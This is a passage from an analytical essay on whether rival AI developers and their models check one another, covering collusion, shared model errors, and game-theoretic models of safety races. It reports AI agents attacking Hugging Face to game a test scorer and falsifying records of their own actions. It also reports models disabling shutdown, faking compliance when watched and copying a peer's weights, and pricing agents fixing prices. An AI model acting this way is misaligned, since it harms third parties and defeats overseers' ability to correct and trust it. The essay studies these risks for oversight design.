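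The paper's simplest version rests on eight assumptions, four of which it later relaxes. The four it keeps include that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, that there is only one round, and that the two sides cannot bargain. The paper defends the last by arguing that a follower gains little from making concessions, because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. That seems plausible for two machines with no higher authority over them, but it is less convincing for two companies in one country, where courts can enforce a contract and police can arrest an executive, at least while those institutions still work.

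In the model, the follower also starts its defence only after its own AI has matured, but people can start earlier if the leader helps them. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview before its public release so they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Such a head start can greatly shorten defence time. But Anthropic decided who received it, and a company planning an attack would not have offered it.

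### How close the developers are

So far the lead has changed hands often. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after March 2023 and that no model since has stayed on top nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the summer of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

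This is good evidence that no developer has yet turned a technical lead into a lasting one, but it counts changes in the leading model, not the leading company. Some of the 17 changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded o3, so the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The rate for models that do not reason at length before answering was only 6 points a year. OpenAI introduced the first of these reasoning models that September, and Google took first place with its own in March 2025. So a discovery that more than doubled the pace of progress gave OpenAI a lead of about six months. If future progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead could matter much more, but competitors might also need less time to copy the discovery.

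Open-weight models are further back. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, while Naam estimates three. By the formula, the leader is twice as capable as a model four months behind if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Freely available models might be a useful check at the slower rate but a weak one at the faster rate.

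The four-month figure also slightly understates how far behind the followers are, because it measures the time since a closed model first reached the level that open models have now. The average gap to the leader was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* makes the same distinction using another index. It places the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind a closed model of equal ability, but well below the strongest closed model at the time.

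The general gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed. Import AI (2026) reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The cyber result probably matters more for the balance of power, because defenders would need those skills against an intrusion, though attackers can use them too.

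The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* attributes the lead to a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power, which it traces to Nvidia's superior chips and to export controls that keep them from China. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times the training compute adds about 15 index points, or roughly a year of progress. A country's total compute is a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run, but Chinese developers seem somewhat closer to American ones than their chip supply alone would predict.

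In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%, which left about 10% for everyone else. He warns that if advanced AI still needs enormous computing power and can also improve itself, middle-sized powers will never catch up. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, instead expects the industry to become more fragmented and harder for one or two actors to dominate. It argues that military spending and distrust of foreign suppliers will help smaller countries build their own AI industries, especially if customers settle for cheaper systems that are good enough.

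Both could be right, because Chatham House is mostly describing who will sell and use AI, while Segal is mostly describing who will build the strongest systems. A country with a thriving industry in good-enough models would be harder to cut off from ordinary services, but it would still have little protection against a superhuman attacker.

### Rivals with the same suppliers

Companies with competing AI models can still depend on the same few firms. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that seemingly independent models may share a cloud provider, a chip supplier or a route to customers. He also describes how an advantage in computing power can reinforce itself without self-improving AI. More chips allow better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy the next generation of chips.

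Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, but Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The investment has probably helped Anthropic keep competing. But Anthropic also relies on the computing power of a company it is supposed to restrain.

Shortages add to the supplier's power. *The Epoch Brief* for June reported that demand for running AI models appeared to be growing much faster than capacity. The government in the earlier example could replace company A only if B and C each found 50% more computing power almost immediately. In a tight market, they might have to ask for it from a cloud company that owned A or had models that competed with theirs.

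A supplier can also cut off a customer openly. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, chief executive of the code-editor company Windsurf, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time, so the decision made commercial sense. Windsurf could turn to other suppliers, which is a benefit of having several. But five days would be far too little notice for a tax office, and Segal warns that AI companies could do the same to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

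Large states are in a stronger position, though they depend on suppliers too. Segal describes how the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, then punished the company by designating it a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran.

Public rankings also leave out models that developers haven't released. Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own when only Anthropic and its chosen partners had access to it. Such a restriction makes sense for safety, since criminals would want the same tool. But until the public release, Anthropic and its partners could have used the model to look for weaknesses in other people's systems, while most of those people could not use it to defend themselves. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would remove that advantage, but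 it would also make the attack tools available to every buyer.

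## Whether rival AI systems check one another or act together

A country could have several suppliers with equally strong models and still be unprotected, because the models might not expose one another's misconduct. Suppose a tax office asks company B's model to review software written by company A's agents, and the software contains a hidden instruction to obey A's chief executive. B's model might find the instruction and leave it out of its report, which would be collusion, or it might miss the instruction because both models misread the same kind of code, which would be a shared flaw. The tax office gets the same clean report either way, but the remedies differ. Keeping the models from communicating can break up collusion, but it doesn't prevent a mistake that each would make on its own.

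### Why collusion might be fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that people could safely use many untrustworthy AI systems by having them check one another. He rejected the common assumption that very intelligent systems would inevitably band together against people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his later restatement, keeps the same list of conditions:

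| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Who must take part | Only some | All of them |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

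Whether adding more AI systems makes a plot less likely to succeed depends on both how many of them the plot needs and whether they decide independently. Suppose each system would join a plot with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If the plot needs both of two systems, the chance that both join is 81%. If it needs all of 20, the chance is 12%. But if any ten of the 20 are enough, it is practically certain that enough will join. And if the systems are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90% however many there are.

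Drexler proposes using AI in ways that make collusion harder. Some models would compete to propose plans and others to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would report on their progress. A single honest critic could then expose a deceptive plan. A model that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards would also have little opportunity to build trust with an accomplice.

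This is an argument that safe combinations exist, and it mainly concerns systems that answer questions for a designer who controls what they know. In the AI market, by contrast, a handful of companies train their models on much the same public text, and their agents can meet repeatedly on the open internet. The companies' conflicting interests are a reason to expect their models to act independently of one another, but a model does not necessarily pursue its maker's interests.

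### How rivals might strike a bargain

Systems with different goals can still gain from a deal. Two misaligned systems of equal strength might each want control of the world's resources. If either exposes the other, investigators examine both and shut both down. If both keep quiet until people can no longer stop them, they can split the resources or fight over them with even chances of winning. Keeping quiet is better for both unless one would rather lose everything than see the other win. A designer could try to train two systems with exactly opposed goals, but that would require much finer control over a model's goals than anyone has now.

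Drexler's conditions suggest changing the systems' incentives instead. If people promise to keep running a system that exposes its partner, it may prefer that to relying on the partner's silence. But a misaligned system might doubt that people would keep their promise once they had examined it too. People who worry about collusion also expect highly capable systems to predict one another's behaviour well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages, and expect humans to be excluded because they could not make such predictions.

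*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a bargain between states' AI systems. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are in an arms race, and each relies on a misaligned superintelligence. The two systems propose a peace treaty under which they will be replaced by a jointly designed successor that protects both countries. The governments accept with relief, but the successor's goals are actually a compromise between those of the two AIs, and it later wipes out humanity.

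In the other ending, an aligned American system and a misaligned Chinese one also reach a deal, and the Chinese system betrays its own government. A bargain between AIs can therefore benefit some people at the expense of others. *AI 2027* is fiction, so it shows how a bargain could work without showing that one is likely. The first ending also depends on both governments letting a system that neither can inspect enforce the treaty, a mistake they could avoid.

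### Price-fixing without a conspiracy

The longest-running experiments on collusion between programs concern prices. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs could not communicate. Each saw earlier prices and tried to increase its own long-run profit. With two sellers, the programs typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion was weaker with four sellers, but the programs still gained more than half of the cartel's extra profit.

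Those programs needed long training and had no information beyond their one market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The agents' instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in wording affected how high the prices went.

By 2026 agents were also making explicit agreements. Andon Labs, which has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. It also steered a competitor towards expensive suppliers, so colluding on prices did not stop it from undermining a rival.

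The agents in the pricing experiments did roughly what their owners would want, and customers paid higher prices as a result. Aligning each agent more closely with its owner would not solve that problem and might make the agents better at keeping prices high. The experiments are strong evidence that rivalry can fail to protect outsiders, but weaker evidence that rival systems would join a coup. Sellers can keep prices high just by not undercutting one another, while a group that wants to seize power has to act together and hide what it is doing.

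### Models that protect other models

In the earlier example, the government survived cancelling A's access because companies B and C took over. B's and C's models would have had to help shut down A's agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested how eight models from American and Chinese developers behave when an instruction threatens another model. The eight included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

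*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. The researchers did not tell the model to protect that AI, only about their past interactions. All eight models sometimes intervened. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied a model's parameters to another machine. They did this more for peers that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also for peers they recognised as uncooperative. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

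The researchers did not settle why. They suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps even "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). Knowing the cause would help predict what models will do elsewhere, but a government trying to shut down A's agents would have a problem regardless.

The 99% is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of the typical rate. OpenBrain is also the name of the leading American company in *AI 2027*, so a model that recognised the name might have continued a familiar story about disobedient machines. The models were also protecting a peer from deletion, and a model that would save a harmless peer might still report one that was stealing money. Reporting of that kind is closer to the check that rival AI systems would need to provide.

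### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of unplanned cooperation happened in July 2026, when OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. Many of those agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning to reconstruct what followed.

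Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. By 13 July, five days after the first message, roughly 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not complete.

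The agents developed a division of labour. One of them issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents often passed on parts of the work they received. They adopted words for claiming a job, vetoing a step or telling others to stop, though they still got into conflicts and duplicated work. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chance of passing. The recruits often had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so this was often less of a sacrifice than it looks.

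Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but expected it to help the group. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but the attack still went ahead.

The 90% figure describes 533 agents that had already spent hours on an unauthorised message board, often looking for ways to cheat, so it is not the chance that any AI agent would join an attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never appeared on the board, but a small fraction was still enough to attack another company.

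All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, mainly an unreleased one that the company described as highly persistent. The case therefore shows coordination among copies and closely related models, and is weaker evidence of what Claude and GPT would do together. Almost all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The agents had similar training and a common aim, communicated freely, saw one another's results and could carry on without any agent that refused. Only their large number should have made collusion harder, and that alone didn't prevent it.

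The investigation had limits. OpenAI, which paused some training after the incident, chose the period for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the main model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It found that at least 96 agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, but it missed other cases. Wijk and colleagues attribute this mostly to the complexity of the falsifications, and nothing suggests that the model was protecting related models. Still, a reviewer with the same training as the systems it reviews may have trouble noticing the things those systems hide well.

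### Mistakes that models share

Shared mistakes can cancel most of the benefit of having several reviewers. Suppose three models each miss 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of flaws. But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot they share, all three miss about 5% of flaws, 50 times as many. Adding ten more models with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%.

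In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. In the larger collection, when two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller one, which had fewer options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

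Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest and people might choose it too. But models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared makers and designs. Buying from a second company therefore reduces shared errors, but by less than it seems to.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Many of those rejected may have been poor candidates, so the comparison exaggerates the harm. The simulation still shows how someone misjudged by one company's AI could be misjudged in the same way by the next company's.

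To compare models of different ability, researchers have to allow for the fact that two very accurate models will agree often without sharing any flaw. The basic correction is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (81% + 1%). If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, halfway from independence to complete overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability that each model gave to every option.

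They then had nine models judge whether the answers of 39 models were right, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects real quality, because good models resemble good judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant. One model from the Chinese developer Alibaba marked a smaller model in its own family as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

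Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI reviewers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. But the models in both papers are old, and answering exam questions is very different from searching software for a hidden loyalty. These results therefore don't show how often today's leading models would miss the same sabotage.

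### What would make the systems independent

Different training is the main protection against shared flaws, but models from different companies may still be trained in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that their trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that it might persist even in models with an unusual internal design. They also know of no easy way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. A buyer can still choose reviewers by which mistakes they make. Suppose one reviewer finds 90% of all flaws but only 40% of the flaws that A's agents overlook, while another finds 80% and 70%, respectively. The second is much better for checking A's agents, despite its lower overall score.

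Developers have their own reason to want this variety. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, and the stronger models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models.

Separate ownership helps with a different problem, that a company may tell its own model to overlook something. It helps little if one company depends on the other, as Anthropic partly depends on Google. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, they had different owners and separately trained systems, but they shared an interest in avoiding strict regulation.

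The reviewer also needs an incentive to find faults. A developer could reward it during training for confirmed faults, penalize it for false alarms, and never let its score depend on whether the system under review succeeds. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could instead benefit from one another's cheating, because a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task.

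Communication is the hardest part to get right. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, but a shared service broke that isolation. Reviewers should share no storage with the systems they review, and they should report directly to people through a route those systems cannot alter. Records of what each system did should also be kept where no agent can edit them. But well-behaved AIs could form a coalition against a dangerous one only if they can talk and verify one another's intentions, and AIs could also use any open channel for that purpose to form a coalition against people. As a compromise, the systems could exchange warnings in a fixed format that people can read and keep, though very capable systems might learn to hide messages in it.

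Before relying on this arrangement, a government could test it by planting known faults in some of the software that A's agents produce. If B's model misses a certain kind of fault no matter who wrote the software, it probably has a blind spot, and the government needs a reviewer with different training. If B's model catches the fault in software written by people but leaves it out of reports on A's agents, the government should suspect collusion or favouritism and cut the connection between B's model and A's agents. The planted faults have to look real, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test.

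## Why rivals spend less on safety

Planting faults, keeping reviewers apart and waiting for their reports all take time, and a developer with rivals close behind may think it has none to spare. Cotra objected to plural AI for this reason, and economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of the problem. Rivalry makes a disaster more likely in nearly all of these models, but the models differ on how much more likely, and on whether rivals become more careful when the possible disaster is worse.

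### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

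Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 1, so letting the leader win is worth nothing to the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of success. The runner-up therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. They stop cutting when the leader's safety level reaches 0.2, where the risk of disaster is 80%, because the runner-up could then only draw level by taking no precautions at all.

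Teams that mind losing less stop sooner. With an enmity of 0.5 and the leader's safety at 0.4, the runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and no more than 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, if the leader's safety is s, overtaking pays when

s − lead > s × (1 − e)

which is the same as s > lead ÷ e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of lead ÷ e, up to the maximum of 1. For a lead of 0.2:

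| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

This quantifies Cotra's idea of slack. When losing the race is as bad for the leader as a disaster, it can give up its whole lead for safety, but no more.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the expected risk is therefore n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 91% for ten. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 42% for two teams but only to 82% for ten, because the best of ten rarely has a large lead.

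Risk also falls if talent and resources matter more than recklessness. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, a team can still gain no more than 1 by dropping all its precautions. The risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 then falls from 67% to 42%.

### What the teams know about one another

Those figures assume that every team knows every capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The second case sounds odd, but they thought it close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks:

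| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Competing teams are always safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has to set its precautions for an average race, and a small cut in those precautions usually wouldn't change who won. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When teams know everyone's capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if another is close behind.

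More knowledge usually raises the risk but sometimes lowers it. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, two teams that each know only their own capability run a 56% risk, and publishing both capabilities lowers it to 42%. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and the range of capabilities is wide. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Real developers publish test scores and watch one another closely, so this case probably doesn't describe them.

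The finding about information depends on the teams choosing only once. They can use what they learn about a rival to decide how far to cut back on safety, but not to check whether the rival is keeping a promise or to respond if it breaks one.

### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that rivals would not slow down however bad the possible disaster was, because it would hit everyone no matter who caused it.

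Tan's model has two players, which could be companies or countries. The first to deploy its AI pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is aligned and produces a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Suppose the AI has an even chance of being aligned, each player loses 100 in a disaster, deployment costs 10, and the follower gains nothing. Leading then beats following whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. With a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each would rather go first even though both would be better off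 if nobody deployed.

Tan calls this range, from 20 to 120 in the example, the "suicide region". If the loss from the disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 1,020. A worse disaster therefore makes more of the deployments irrational for the players taken together, without making anyone deploy later. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious.

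Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%, going first seems to lower the risk for everyone. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D × (0.5 − 0.4), which is 10 in the example. That equals the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small. If both players think this way about each other, the more worried one has the stronger reason to hurry.

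The argument's weakness is that each player compares only deploying now with letting its rival deploy now. The disaster cancels out of that comparison because waiting can't reduce the danger if the rival deploys anyway. But Tan also assumes that the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research, so the danger would fall for both players if both waited. The result therefore fits the last days of a race better than the years before it. Tan acknowledges this when discussing earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that players deciding before a race starts can settle on restraint if they would lose more from a misaligned AI than they would gain from coming first.

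### When two firms can hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable of the two systems stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good at any moment, and the risk may grow as that system gets further ahead of safety research.

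Suppose that working at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 6%, so if both race, each firm's profits grow by 4% a year. Safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms slow down to match it, their profits grow by only 2% a year, but they run no risk. For simplicity, assume that once capability is ahead of safety, the yearly risk is the same however large the gap.

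| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

The lower limit is the extra growth each firm gets when both race (4% − 2% = 2%). If the risk is smaller than that, both are better off racing. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing to half speed alone, which is half of the 10% that its own progress adds to its profits, or 5%. Above that limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger depends on the most capable system, which is the leader's. The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is what a firm's own progress adds to its profits, and β is what its rival's progress takes away.

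The middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model matters most for the dispute over racing. In that range, a firm does best to match its rival, whether the rival is pacing or racing. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects that description. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Once both are pacing, the threat that the other will race from then on keeps each from speeding up.

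So the prospect of a worse disaster deters these firms, though it doesn't deter Tan's players. Faster safety research and more patient owners also make pacing easier to sustain. The firms in the model care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily.

In the model, the leader keeps racing if capability is already far ahead of safety when the firms consider slowing down. A pause would have to last a long time, and existing systems would stay dangerous throughout. The model's pacing arrangement also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, which a real company might find hard to accept.

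Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can hide new models for six months. If its rival works at half speed so that safety research can keep up, the firm can work at full speed and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up unless the leader slows down. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is high enough, firms keep pace with safety research however long the delay in discovery. At intermediate levels of risk, they do so only if the delay is short enough, and at lower levels no amount of openness helps.

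Here openness makes a disaster less likely, while in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it usually makes one more likely. The results differ because rivals already committed to racing have a reason to cut safety spending further when they learn that a competitor is close, while rivals trying to hold back need to see each other's progress to know that nobody is cheating. Publishing capabilities could therefore do harm if there is no arrangement to slow down, but such an arrangement probably won't last unless rivals publish their capabilities.

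### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Companies might hurry because they want money sooner, because others would bear much of the harm, or because being first wins customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate and measure these reasons.

In the model, three companies begin with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and try to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and its findings protect every later model, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous level. A disaster at any company destroys what all three hope to gain. If there is no disaster, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that reaches the goal earlier is more likely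 to win it.

Gan asks how much safer an extra month must make the world before a company will accept the delay. Gan measures this gain in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of disaster when that probability is small.

| Reason to hurry | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Money is worth more sooner | 0.0025 |
| The other two companies bear most of the added danger | 0.005 |
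| An earlier arrival improves the odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| Total | about 0.083 |

If the three companies had to move at a common speed, only the first reason would remain. Nobody could get ahead, and together they would bear all the danger. They would then accept a month's delay for about a thirty-third of the reduction in hazard they would require when racing. They would finish in 69 months instead of 18, with a 6% risk of disaster instead of 75%.

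These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. To size the prize effect, Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, found that the first two reasons could not explain so much haste, and made the prize effect large enough to explain the rest.

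Removing one reason at a time shows how each affects the risk. If arriving early no longer helps a company win the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is most of the way to 6%. If each company has to count all the danger its own research creates, but the contest for the prize continues, the risk falls only to 33%. The order of removal matters because the two reasons multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

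Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and harm to others accounts for the larger share. So Gan's work gives good reason to think both causes matter, but it doesn't show which matters more.

### What an extra rival adds

The effect of adding rivals depends on the resources they bring. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so the AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Firms can expect to gain from the race until their number passes a critical point, after which they race even though they expect to lose by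 it, much like the players in Tan's suicide region.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but whether it makes a disaster more or less likely depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. A chip shortage, for example, would slow every firm down without necessarily making the result safer.

In Armstrong's and Gan's models, a new rival brings its own resources. The table compares the two models. For Armstrong's, it uses public capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. The single-developer figures follow from each model's assumptions, since a company with no rivals has no reason to cut corners on safety.

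| Developers | Risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model | Risk in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% |

The two models agree at three developers only by coincidence, because Gan chose 75% as a starting point. But in both models, adding a second developer causes most of the loss in safety, and adding a fourth and fifth makes little difference. Gan's figure stops rising at four because the companies are already putting every chip they can into research. If this is roughly right, an industry that went from five leading developers to three would gain little safety, and outsiders would lose two potential allies against a company that tried to take control.

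Gan assumes in the column that the industry is equally dangerous at a given speed whether two companies or five are doing the work. If each additional company instead adds its own danger, companies may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

The low risk that the models give for a single developer covers only accidental disasters, not the possibility that a company without rivals uses its AI to take over a government. It also depends on the assumption that the developer understands the danger and wants to avoid it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can, under the right conditions, be as careful as one, so adding a second developer does not always raise the risk.

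### People and language models in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race by having them play rival developers in pairs. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then gave the same game to language models and compared the models' choices with those of 340 people.

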